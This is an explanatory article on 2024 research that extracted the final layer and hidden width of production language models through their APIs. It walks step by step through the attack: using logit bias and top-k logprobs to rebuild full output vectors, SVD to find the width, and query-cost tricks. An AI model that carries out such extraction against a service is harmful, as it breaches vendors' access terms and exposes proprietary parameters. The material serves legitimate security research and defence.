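# Stealing the final layer and hidden dimension of production language models

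## How language models produce probabilities and what an API reveals

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the internals of their strongest models secret and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes a customer's text and a few settings and returns the model's output. In 2024 two research groups showed that ordinary use of an API could reveal some of these internals. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, except for a choice of coordinates that outputs alone cannot determine. It also recovered the width of three more, meaning the length of the vector a model computes just before its last layer. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary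 Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) presented a very similar method at about the same time. The second group was more interested in what customers could do with the method, such as detecting when a company quietly changes the model it serves.

### From a prompt to a probability

Models read and write text in tokens, which in English range from a single character to a whole word, according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. The set of tokens a model can output is its vocabulary, and v is the vocabulary's size. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, v was around 50,000. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* gives some examples: "Paris" is token 40313, and " Paris" with a space in front is token 6342. The rarer lower-case " paris" has no token of its own, so the model has to produce " par" and then "is". Vocabularies have tended to grow, and GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens,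 though LLaMA, a family of models whose weights Meta released, has 32,000.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". The model converts the tokens to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, which in nearly all current models use the transformer design. For the next token's position, the stack outputs a list of d numbers called the hidden vector, h, where d is the hidden dimension, or width. All the information the network has computed about the next token must fit in this vector. In the LLaMA models, d ranges from 4,096 to 8,192.

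The last layer turns them into one score per token. It is a matrix W with v rows and d columns, the output projection matrix, and the scores are

z = Wh.

Each row of W belongs to one token. To compute the logit for " Paris", the model multiplies each entry of the " Paris" row by the matching entry of h and adds up the products. With a v of 32,000 and a d of 4,096, W holds about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of a model with 7 billion parameters. With a v of 100,000 and the same d, it holds about 410 million. Because d is much smaller than v, the v logits cannot vary independently, and both of the 2024 attacks depend on this.

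Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If someone added 5 to every logit, the top and bottom of this fraction would both grow by a factor of e⁵ and no probability would change. Probabilities therefore fix the differences between logits and leave their common level unknown. The natural logarithm of a token's probability is its logprob, and taking logs of the formula gives

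log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

For a given prompt, the second term is the same for every token, so subtracting one token's logprob from another's cancels it and leaves exactly the difference between their logits. An attacker can therefore use logprobs in place of logits.

The software then chooses a token, normally by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again for the next position. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens more heavily and values above 1 flatten the distribution. Because logits can't be divided by zero, a temperature of zero by convention means always choosing the token with the largest logit.

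### What vendors withhold, and why

Publishing a model's weights, which include W, would let anyone run it. Vendors also withhold facts that are far from enough to run a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute or data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly about competition, and that safety would become a more important reason as models grew more capable of harm. Google likewise withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2.

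Part of the safety argument is technical and predates chatbots. Someone with a model's parameters can directly compute which small changes to an input will fool it, and can probe it for traces of private training data. Both tasks require trial and error for anyone who sees only the outputs.

Width alone reveals much less, but it is a fair clue to a model's size. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known transformers with a d of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, because networks much narrower or wider than usual for their size often perform worse. The inference can fail badly for a mixture-of-experts model, which may have far more total parameters than its width suggests because it contains many alternative sub-networks and runs only some of them on each token.

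### The settings that matter

The attack would be easy if an API returned the full list of logits with every answer, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API did this. Finlayson and colleagues suggest one reason is that 100,000 numbers per token are a lot to send. They add that vendors may also want to prevent abuse, since full outputs are useful for training an imitation of the model.

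Some vendors instead offered only the top-k logprobs, meaning the logprobs of the k most likely tokens at each position. The maximum k was 5 when OpenAI published *Using logprobs* (2023), and it is 20 in the company's current API reference. Developers use these numbers to judge how strongly a model favours an answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model sorts headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion making a debut with a symphony orchestra, it assigns 97.23% to "Art" and 1.39% to "Sports". A developer might send headlines with less clear-cut results to a human. Developers can also use logprobs to show autocomplete suggestions only above some threshold, or to check whether a retrieved document contains enough to answer a question.

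The attacks also need a setting called logit bias. The user lists tokens with a number for each, and the API adds those numbers to the tokens' logits before sampling, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. In early 2024 OpenAI accepted biases for up to 300 tokens per request, each between −100 and 100. A bias of −100 effectively bans a token and a bias of 100 effectively forces it, because adding 100 to a logit multiplies the token's odds against an unbiased token by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. An OpenAI help page gives the example of "Once upon a", which a model will almost certainly continue with "time". With a bias of −100 on the tokens for "time" with and without a leading space, the model produced "midnight dreary" and continued with Poe. Latitude used logit bias to let players ban words from their stories. Smaller biases make a token more or less likely without forcing or banning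 it. For a site of microwave recipes, a bias of 1 on the token for "microwave" often had no visible effect, 5 worked, and 10 made the word appear too often.

Neither feature looks dangerous alone. Together they let a user move the logits by a known amount and read off what happens, and Latitude's tutorial, written years before the attacks, contains a small case of it. The company asked GPT-3 for the capital of France and requested the top five logprobs:

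| Token | Logprob, no bias | Logprob, bias of −1 on " Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | −0.88 | −1.61 |
| " par" | −2.04 | −1.72 |
| " France" | −3.95 | −3.66 |
| " The" | −3.97 | −3.66 |
| " fr" | −4.02 | −3.76 |

In the first run, " Paris" has a probability of 41%, and the five tokens together have about 60%. The other 40% is spread over some 50,000 tokens that the user cannot see. In the second run, " Paris" falls and the other four rise, because the probabilities must still sum to one. The logprob gap between " Paris" and " par" shrinks from 1.15 to 0.12, a change of 1.03, which is close to the one unit of bias. So the API computed the logprobs after applying the bias. A large positive bias would lift an unlikely token into the visible top five, where the user could read its logprob and subtract the bias. OpenAI has since changed how the logit bias and logprobs settings interact.

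Latitude ran these requests at temperature zero, where the model picks the token with the largest logit. With a bias of −1, the model still answered " Paris" because its logit remained the largest. With a bias of −10, the answer began with " par" instead. The switch should come when the bias passes about −1.15, since the two tokens' logits originally differed by about 1.15. A user could therefore measure this gap without seeing any logprobs by trying different biases until the answer switched, but this would take many more requests.

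The post announcing the results of Carlini and colleagues, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says Anthropic's models were not vulnerable, because the company had never offered logit bias.

### What the attacker is assumed to have

Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who can send prompts and permitted settings and read the replies, but has no prior knowledge of the parameters. They also rule out side channels, such as timing how long the server takes to respond. By contrast, the attack by Wei and colleagues (2020) recovered the sizes of all of a network's hidden layers but needed the attacker's program to run on the same server as the model.

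The paper considers APIs that reveal progressively less. The first returns every logit and serves only to develop the mathematics. The next offers top-k logprobs with logit bias, as OpenAI's API did, and the last offers logit bias without logprobs. A mathematically sound attack could still pose no threat if it needed a billion queries, so the paper measures each attack in tokens, because vendors charge by the token, and in queries, because vendors limit how many a customer may send in a given time.

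The only assumption Finlayson and colleagues make about the model itself is that it ends in a matrix W and a softmax, as described above. The layers underneath could be any kind of neural network.

### Copying behaviour and recovering parameters

"Model stealing" covers two different aims, which *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) named accuracy and fidelity, the terms later work uses. An attacker seeking accuracy wants a model that does the victim model's task well, while one seeking fidelity wants a model that reproduces the victim's answers, including the wrong ones. For example, if the victim misclassifies a particular husky as a wolf, a faithful copy should make the same mistake, but an accurate copy should label it a husky.

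To get an accurate model, an attacker usually sends the victim model many inputs, collects its answers and trains a new model on them. This neither requires nor reveals the victim's parameters. For language models, it is called distillation. It suits an attacker who wants a working product cheaply. Fidelity matters more to someone preparing another attack, who needs a stand-in that fails on the same inputs as the original.

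Perfect fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy and the victim give the same output for every possible input. Even this would not give the attacker the victim's exact weights. Jagielski and colleagues explain why using networks built from ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If all the weights going into such a unit are doubled and all those coming out are halved, the network still computes the same function. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the output unchanged. Queries can therefore at best narrow the victim down to a family of networks that behave identically.

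In 2024, Carlini and colleagues sought fidelity for only the final layer. They recovered weights that match the model's own, up to an ambiguity of this same general sort. This does not give them a working copy of the model, because all the earlier layers are still missing.

### Why earlier exact attacks stopped short of language models

Researchers could already recover whole networks almost exactly, provided the networks were small and of the right type. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extracted a network of about 100,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, using some 3 million queries and less than an hour. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its output changes at a constant rate until some unit crosses zero, where the rate jumps. The attack finds these points, works out each unit's weights from the size of the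 jump in each direction, and recovers the layers one at a time, starting from the input. The attacker must know the architecture beforehand, feed in arbitrary real numbers, adjust them by minute amounts and read complete outputs in 64-bit precision. A language model's API allows almost none of this. Its inputs are discrete tokens, which cannot be adjusted by minute amounts, and its outputs are partial and less precise. Language models also use smoother activation functions than ReLU, along with attention and normalisation steps that the method cannot handle, and a model of 7 billion parameters is 70,000 times larger than the digit-recognition network.

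Carlini and colleagues therefore started with the last layer, which is a single matrix multiplication. Only a softmax is applied to its output before the user sees it, and taking logarithms undoes the softmax up to an additive constant. The components that are harder to analyze all come before the last layer. The attacker does not need to understand them or choose what they compute, as long as different prompts produce different hidden vectors.

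## What linear algebra says can be recovered from logits

This analysis assumes an idealised API that returns all v logits, but it also applies if an attacker has rebuilt the full list from partial answers. The attacker sends n different prompts and uses the answers as the columns of a v × n matrix Q. Each column equals Wh for some hidden vector h, and the attacker sees neither W nor h.

### Outputs in a small subspace

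Multiplying W by h amounts to adding up the columns of W, each weighted by one entry of h:

z = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d.

A different prompt changes the weights but not the columns. All the sums that d fixed columns can produce form a linear subspace, a flat region through the origin, with at most d dimensions. This is Theorem 1 of Finlayson and colleagues, who call the subspace the model's image; a plainer name is the output subspace. If v is 100,000 and d is 4,096, the logits lie in a subspace with at most 4,096 dimensions, out of a possible 100,000. Similarly, a point on a tabletop has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers are enough to locate it.

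A toy model with v = 4 and d = 2 makes this concrete. Its tokens are A, B, C and D.

| Token | Row of W | Logit for h = (2, 1) | Logit for h = (1, 3) | Logit for h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The third output is twice the first minus the second: 2 × (2, 1, 3, 1) − (1, 3, 4, −2) = (3, −1, 2, 4). The hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) point in different directions, so the hidden vector for any other prompt is some combination of them, and the model's output for that prompt is the same combination of the first two outputs.

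The logits of A and B also determine the other two, since C's logit is always their sum and D's is always A's minus B's. An attacker can fill in the missing logits without knowing W. Suppose the attacker has the first two outputs and learns only that a new one begins with 3 and −1. The new output is a times the first plus b times the second, so 2a + b = 3 and a + 3b = −1. Solving gives a = 2 and b = −1, and these weights yield 2 for C and 4 for D. In a real model, d known logits determine the remaining v − d, provided that the d tokens have linearly independent rows in W, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. An attacker who has collected d independent full outputs can therefore complete each later one from a small fraction of its entries.

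Researchers knew about this limit, and considered it a defect, years before anyone used it to attack a model. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) considered a table with a row for every context and a column for every token, where each entry is the token's true log-probability in that context. The table's rank is the number of its linearly independent rows. They proved that if d is smaller than the rank minus one, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful its other layers are. They called this limit the softmax bottleneck.

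Whether this limit matters depends on the rank of real language, which nobody can compute. Yang and colleagues suspected that it is very high, because small differences in context change what comes next. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American history. They tested this indirectly by building a model that averages the probabilities from several softmaxes. Its log-probabilities are no longer a linear function of any hidden vector, so the limit does not apply to it. The model predicted text better than the standard design on several benchmarks, but not on a character-level task, where the vocabulary is smaller than d and there is no bottleneck. The standard design, which applies a single softmax to Wh, still became the norm, and the attacks can exploit models that use it.

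### Counting the dimensions

If H is the d-by-n matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors, then Q = WH. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, and neither W nor H can have a rank above d, so the rank of Q is at most d. Carlini and colleagues prove this as Lemma 4.1 and add that the rank is exactly d under two assumptions:

- W has rank d, so no column of W is a combination of the others.
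- H has rank d, so the hidden vectors for the chosen prompts span all d dimensions. This takes at least d prompts.

If W has rank d, then Wh is zero only when h is zero. Multiplying by W therefore can't make independent hidden vectors dependent, so WH has rank d, the same as H.

An attacker who does not know d can find it by adding prompts until the rank stops growing. Each new output normally raises the rank by one until the outputs span the subspace, after which the rank stays at d.

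Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a trained network. Carlini and colleagues consider a failure very unlikely, since the columns of W would have to be linearly dependent, or the hidden vectors for all the prompts would have to have no component in some direction. Many models apply LayerNorm just before W, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and then rescales the vector. After the subtraction the entries sum to zero, which leaves only d − 1 free dimensions and would, on its own, cause the second kind of failure. But all the models with LayerNorm that Carlini and colleagues surveyed then add a learned bias vector, which restores the rank to d. With exact arithmetic, the count is never too high, and it is too low if either assumption fails.

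The standard tool for finding a rank is singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any matrix as

Q = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, in the space of outputs for U and the space of prompts for V. Σ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries, the singular values, are non-negative and in decreasing order. Each singular value measures how far the collected outputs extend along the corresponding column of U, and the number of non-zero singular values is the rank. For the three toy outputs, the singular values are √45 ≈ 6.71, √30 ≈ 5.48 and 0, so the rank is 2.

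Rounding complicates this, because production models may use 16 or 8 bits per number. If D's last logit in the toy example comes back as 4.01 instead of 4, the singular values become about 6.71, 5.48 and 0.0024. All three are above zero, so counting the nonzero values would give 3. Carlini and colleagues therefore divide each singular value by the next and look for the largest ratio. 6.71/5.48 is about 1.2, while 5.48/0.0024 is over 2,000, so the answer is 2. Ratios are safer than differences because genuine singular values can vary greatly in size. With values of 1,000, 10, 5 and 0.001, the largest difference comes after the first value, but the largest ratio comes after the third, which is the correct place to stop counting.

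Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that Weyl's inequality explains why a little noise does no harm. If E is the matrix of errors, adding it to Q moves no singular value by more than the operator norm of E, which is the most that E can stretch a unit vector. In the toy example the norm is 0.01, so the value that should be zero can't exceed 0.01 and the value of 5.48 can't fall below 5.47. To hide the gap between them, the errors would need a norm comparable to the smallest genuine singular value. An attacker still has to judge which singular values are large enough to count, and could undercount the dimensions if the model barely used some of them, since their singular values would look like noise.

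The attacker can find d from the logits of somewhat more than d tokens, instead of all v, as long as the tokens are the same for every prompt. The rows of Q for those tokens normally have the same rank as the full matrix.

### Why logprobs serve as well as logits

Since each logprob is the logit minus a term L that all tokens in one output share, the average logprob over all v tokens is the average logit minus L. Subtracting this average from each logprob removes L:

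log pᵢ − mean(log p) = zᵢ − mean(z).

Statisticians call the operation on the left the centred log-ratio transform. In the toy model, the first output has logits (2, 1, 3, 1) and logprobs of about (−1.49, −2.49, −0.49, −2.49). Subtracting the mean logprob, −1.74, from each logprob gives (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75), the same four numbers as subtracting the mean logit, 1.75, from each logit.

The one thing the attacker cannot recover is the average logit, a single number for each output that has no effect on the probabilities.

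Centring is a linear operation, so centred outputs still lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, and the SVD still works on them. Finlayson and colleagues extend this result to the probabilities themselves in their Theorem 2. Probability distributions over v tokens form a vector space if "adding" two of them means multiplying them token by token and rescaling the result to sum to one, and "multiplying by c" means raising every probability to the power c and rescaling. Softmax is a linear map under these definitions, so it maps the output subspace to a subspace of probability distributions that also has at most d dimensions.

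Using logprobs instead of logits can change the recovered dimension by one. If some hidden vector raises all the logits equally, softmax erases that direction, and an attacker who centres the logprobs will find d − 1. An attacker who does not centre them may find d + 1, because L varies by prompt and can add a dimension. Yang and colleagues proved that shifting whole outputs by constants never changes the rank by more than one. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, define centred logits the same way and report that centring made little difference in their experiments.

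Adding the same vector u to every row of W changes every logit by the same amount, u·h, which softmax ignores. From logprobs, an attacker can therefore learn the rows of W only relative to their average. In the rest of the argument, the logits are treated as known.

### Recovering the last layer up to a change of basis

The decomposition that reveals d also yields most of W, as Carlini and colleagues show in part (i) of Lemma 4.2. Suppose the attacker keeps only the d genuine singular values, so that U has d columns, Σ is d by d and V has d columns. Then

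WH = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular and have length one, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by V on the right gives

WHV = UΣ.

HV is a d-by-d matrix. If we call it G, then UΣ = WG. The attacker has computed U and Σ, so they know the product WG but not W or G.

For the three toy outputs, the result is:

| Token | True row of W | Recovered row of WG |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (3.46, 1.41) |
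| B | (0, 1) | (1.73, −2.83) |
| C | (1, 1) | (5.20, −1.41) |
| D | (1, −1) | (1.73, 4.24) |

The recovered numbers are very different from those in W, but C's row is still the sum of A's and B's, and D's is still A's minus B's. Multiplying by G preserves every linear relation among the token rows, but not their lengths or the angles between them. The true rows for A and B are perpendicular and have length 1, while the recovered rows have lengths of 3.74 and 3.32 and meet at about 81 degrees.

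The unknown G is the basis ambiguity. The columns of WG span the output subspace, and any other set of d vectors spanning it equals WG for a different invertible G. Recovering WG is therefore equivalent to recovering the output subspace. Finlayson and colleagues note that what they call the image corresponds to the final layer that Carlini's group extracted. Any d independent raw outputs already have this form, since Q = WH and H is then an invertible d-by-d matrix. The SVD helps by combining more than d outputs, which reduces the effect of rounding.

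The outputs leave G undetermined, but G is much smaller than W. If v is 32,000 and d is 4,096, W has 131 million entries and G has 16.8 million, so the outputs determine about 87% of W's degrees of freedom. For a fixed d, this share rises as the vocabulary grows.

A more general theorem confirms that only G is missing. Earlier work had shown that if two models have the same d, assign the same probabilities in every context and satisfy conditions close to those of Lemma 4.1, then an invertible linear map turns one model's token vectors (the rows of W, measured relative to one reference token) into the other's. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extended the result to models of different widths, for which the match holds only for the parts of the vectors that affect the output. The number of dimensions in those parts, which they call the model's effective complexity,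 is at most d. An attacker who measured the rank of centred outputs would find this number.

Researchers studying meaning have often observed, for example, that the difference between a model's vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between its vectors for "lucky" and "luckiest". An invertible linear map keeps parallel lines parallel, so if the rows of W have this pattern, the rows of WG have it too. An attacker could therefore look for such patterns in a secret model's last layer without learning G.

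### Why W itself stays hidden

No number of prompts is enough to recover W exactly. Carlini and colleagues prove this in part (ii) of Lemma 4.2 by constructing a second network that has a different W but gives identical outputs.

The construction is easiest to see when the last step before W is another matrix multiplication, h = Bx. Take any invertible d-by-d matrix S, replace B with SB, and replace W with WS⁻¹. The new network computes the hidden vector Sh, and its logits are

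WS⁻¹ · Sh = Wh.

This is like doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it. The changes cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every prompt.

A transformer needs more adjustments, because each layer adds its output to the hidden vector, and the change S has to apply to every contribution. Carlini's group multiply each layer's output weights by S, so that everything added to the vector is changed in the same way, and its input weights by S⁻¹, so that the layer still computes what it did before.

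Normalisation narrows the choice of S. Transformers normally rescale the running total before each layer uses it, by dividing by a measure of the vector's length. A general S changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so rescaling after S gives a different result from rescaling before it, and the compensation fails. An orthogonal S, meaning a rotation or a reflection, leaves all lengths unchanged, so the argument still holds after a small correction for the learned scale factors. With LayerNorm, S must also preserve the direction in which all entries are equal, up to sign, because LayerNorm subtracts the average. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the impossibility holds for all the common architectures they considered.

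Vendors often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, which could in principle let an attacker identify the true W. Storing weights this way restricts each entry to a small set of values, and of the infinitely many candidates that fit the outputs, only the true W would have all its entries in that set. Finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works, and similar problems are the basis of some public-key cryptography. Carlini and colleagues note that particular instances may still be easy, but they did not attempt one.

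### The ellipsoid

After the SVD, G could be any invertible matrix, so it has d² unknown entries. The impossibility proof shows only that an unknown orthogonal matrix must remain, which has about half as many free parameters. The final normalisation layer provides the information needed to reduce the ambiguity from any invertible matrix to an orthogonal one.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain this using RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm that does not subtract the average. RMSNorm divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, so every vector leaves this step with length √d. Rescaling to length 1 for convenience, call the result x̂. Whatever the prompt, x̂ lies on the surface of the unit sphere in d dimensions. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ, adds a learned bias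 β and applies W:

z = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The multiplications stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, and the bias moves its centre. So the outputs do not fill the output subspace. They all lie on one curved surface inside it.

The toy model shows how this helps. Suppose its hidden vectors (a, b) all have length 1, so that a² + b² = 1, and let x and y be the logits of A and C. Then x = a and y = a + b, which makes b = y − x and gives

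2x² − 2xy + y² = 1.

This is the equation of an ellipse. An attacker who plots enough outputs can fit the curve and then look for a linear map that turns it back into a unit circle. One such map sends (x, y) to (x, y − x). Its inverse has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the rows of W for A and C. The attacker cannot be sure these are the true rows, because following the map with any rotation also produces a unit circle and would give rotated rows. But rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the attacker knows that A's row has length 1, that C's has length √2, and that the angle between them is 45 degrees. The attacker could not have learned these lengths or this angle from WG with an arbitrary G.

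In general, the attacker first uses the SVD to describe each output by d coordinates within the subspace. Fitting an ellipsoid to these points gives a symmetric matrix A and a centre c such that (x − c)ᵀA(x − c) = 1. Factorising A as MᵀM gives a matrix M that maps the ellipsoid back to a unit sphere. The linear map the model uses to stretch the unit sphere into the ellipsoid, followed by M, therefore sends unit vectors to unit vectors. If this holds for enough different vectors, the combined map must be an orthogonal matrix O, and rearranging gives W = UM⁻¹O. This W has the scale γ multiplied into its columns, because the outputs depend only on the combination of the two.

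Finlayson and colleagues (2024) had suggested getting the same result by assuming that all embeddings have length 1, but left this for future work. The ellipsoid method instead relies on a property that the normalisation layer enforces.

The price is a large number of samples. The general equation for a surface of this kind in d dimensions is

Σᵢ≤ⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ = 1.

The ellipsoid's equation has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients aᵢⱼ and d coefficients bᵢ, or d(d + 3)/2 in total, and each output gives one linear equation in them. The toy model would need 5 outputs to determine them. A model with d = 512 needs 131,840, and one with d = 4,096 needs 8,394,752, although slightly more than 4,096 are enough to find the latter's output subspace. The method of Carlini and colleagues uses one more output because it subtracts one output from all the others to make the ellipsoid pass through the origin.

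Computation is a bigger obstacle. Solving N linear equations in N unknowns normally takes about N³ steps. Here N grows with d², so the time grows with d⁶, and doubling d multiplies it by 64. For a d of 4,096, just writing out the equations would take about 70 trillion numbers. Strassen's method for fast matrix multiplication would lower the exponent from 6 to about 5.6, and even a hypothetical solver that took N² steps would need time proportional to d⁴. Rounding errors can also turn the best-fitting surface into something other than an ellipsoid. Some fitting methods guarantee an ellipsoid, but the best one known to Finlayson and colleagues in 2025 also takes time of order d⁶. By contrast, finding WG takes a single SVD, which runs in time of order vd².

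Real normalisation layers add a small constant ε inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so their outputs lie slightly inside the ellipsoid instead of exactly on it. This effect is smaller in larger models. LayerNorm also forces the entries of x̂ to sum to zero, which removes one dimension from the sphere, so the ellipsoid has d − 1 dimensions. The bias shifts the ellipsoid away from the origin.

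Carlini and colleagues propose a test for whether a hidden model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. If an attacker subtracts one output from all the others, the bias cancels, and the rank falls to d − 1 for a model with LayerNorm but stays at d for one with RMSNorm.

### Why the method stops after one layer

Once attackers know WG, they can solve z = (WG)(G⁻¹h) for any output z to recover G⁻¹h, the hidden vector multiplied by G⁻¹. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to repeat the process on the layer below by treating these vectors as its outputs, because the rest of the network is non-linear.

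A non-linearity can raise the rank of a layer's outputs above the size of its input. Suppose a single number t feeds three units, which receive t, 2t and −t. Without a non-linearity, every output is a multiple of (1, 2, −1), so the rank is 1, matching the single input. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output is (1, 2, 0) for t = 1 and (0, 0, 1) for t = −1. These are linearly independent, so the rank is 2 although there is still only one input. Smoother non-linear functions cause the same problem, so the SVD can no longer reliably recover the size of the layer's input.

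Softmax is also non-linear, but the attacker can undo it with logarithms because they know which probability belongs to which token. Inside the network, the non-linearity acts on units whose values are then mixed by further weights and added to the running total. The attacker sees only the mixed result, multiplied by an unknown G⁻¹, so they can't undo the non-linearity unit by unit. The final normalisation also discards the length of the running total.

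Removing the non-linearities from a network would not make its individual layers easier to recover, because two consecutive matrix multiplications are equivalent to one and the outputs would reveal only their product. Unlike the layers below it, the last layer also turns d numbers into many more, so its outputs lie in a small subspace of the output space, whose dimension the attacker measures. The layers below add their results to a vector with only d entries, so there is no comparable subspace to measure.

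Some low-rank structure also extends beyond a single token, but it differs from the structure the softmax bottleneck imposes. Golowich and colleagues built matrices in which each row is a prompt and each column pairs a possible continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the centred logit of that token after the prompt and continuation. In a wide range of open models, they found that such a matrix is close to a low-rank one, although the softmax bottleneck does not require this. They could also generate coherent text for a prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated, nonsensical prompts. The pattern is absent when training begins and appears early in pre-training, so it comes from learning rather than from the architecture. It is also only approximate. The error shrinks gradually as the permitted rank increases, following a power law, with no sharp drop that would reveal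 the width of a layer.

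## Rebuilding full output distributions from restricted APIs

To find the hidden dimension d or the last layer, an attacker needs the logits of thousands of tokens for every prompt, but an API with top-k logprobs shows only 5 or 20. The attacker can use logit bias to bring any chosen token into the visible list, and can rebuild the full output by doing this for the whole vocabulary. The number of requests depends on how much each reply contains, which ranges from several logprobs to a single token of text.

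### Comparing tokens with a reference

If the API returned logits, the attacker could simply add a bias B to five tokens, read their logits, subtract B and move on to the next five. Logprobs are harder to correct because the bias also changes the normalizing term L, which is subtracted from every logit to get its logprob. Promoting an unlikely token makes all the others less likely, by an amount the attacker doesn't know in advance.

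Carlini and colleagues solve this by keeping one unbiased token in view. Let R be the token with the largest logit before any bias. The attacker adds B to the logit of some other token i and reads both logprobs, y_R and y_i, from the same reply. Both contain the same L, so it cancels:

y_R − y_i = z_R − (z_i + B), and therefore z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

Suppose z_R = 5, z_i = −3 and B = 10. The bias raises token i's logit to 7, so y_R − y_i = 5 − 7 = −2, whatever the other tokens' logits are. Adding B gives 8, the true value of z_R − z_i. The formula in the paper's main text subtracts B instead, which would give −12. The equivalent formula in Finlayson and colleagues has the correct sign.

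If the API returns five logprobs, the attacker can promote four tokens at a time, and R stays in the top five because it ranks above every other unbiased token. With k logprobs returned, each query yields k − 1 logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries when k is 5. These logits are relative to R's, which the attacker can set to zero. Finlayson and colleagues send one more query without any bias to read R's original logprob, then use it to convert the relative logits into logprobs for the whole vocabulary.

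Vendors charge by the token, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for ways to get more information from each query. A query needs at least one prompt token and one output token, so getting four logits takes at least two tokens. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they measured another seven tokens of overhead per query, for a total of nine. OpenAI's API could once return logprobs for prompt tokens as well as output tokens. A single long prompt would then have revealed something about the model's output after each of its prefixes, but OpenAI had removed this option.

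Carlini and colleagues replaced this method with one that makes the model repeat a single token. The attacker gives a token x a large bias and four other tokens a slightly smaller one, so that x always wins and the other four fill the remaining places in the top five. Each repetition of x lengthens the text and so creates a new prompt, and the reply contains logprobs for the same five tokens at every position. If the model writes ten tokens, one query yields 40 logits and uses 11 tokens plus overhead. The smaller bias has to be large enough to keep the four tokens in the top five, but not so large that one of them replaces x. They used this version against OpenAI's models.

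### Using all k places

The reference token takes up one of the k places in every reply. The attacker can do without it because probabilities sum to one.

A token's odds are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Finlayson shows in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* that adding b to a single token's logit multiplies its odds by eᵇ, so the attacker divides the observed odds by eᵇ to get the original ones. In Latitude's test with " Paris", a bias of −1 gave a logprob of −1.61, which is a probability of 20% and odds of 0.25. Dividing by e⁻¹ gives odds of 0.68, or a probability of 40%, close to the 41% measured without a bias.

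The same reasoning works for k tokens at once. Let P′ be the sum of their probabilities after the attacker has added B to each. All the other tokens together have 1 − P′. Removing the bias would divide the weight of the k tokens by e^B and leave the rest alone, so rescaling the total to one gives

pᵢ = e^(−B) p′ᵢ / (1 − P′ + e^(−B) P′).

Carlini and colleagues derive the same formula from a system of linear equations. The unknowns are the exponentials of the k logits, and each returned logprob supplies one equation. The system's matrix is a diagonal matrix minus a constant, so it can be inverted by hand. They also give a general version for an attacker who can't choose which tokens come back or which biases apply. This version needs at least v − 1 returned logprobs, and a least-squares fit can use any extra ones to improve precision.

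This reduces the number of queries per output from 25,000 to 20,000 in theory, but it often fails numerically because the formula depends on 1 − P′, which can become too small to measure. Suppose five tokens have a combined probability of one in 10,000. A B of 20 raises this to about 99.998%, and the remaining 0.002% is still measurable. With a B of 40, the remainder is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the API reports 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, P′ rounds to 1. The formula then gives pᵢ = p′ᵢ, as if the bias had no effect. A small B avoids this but may leave the tokens outside the top five. The right value depends on the logits the attacker is trying to find.

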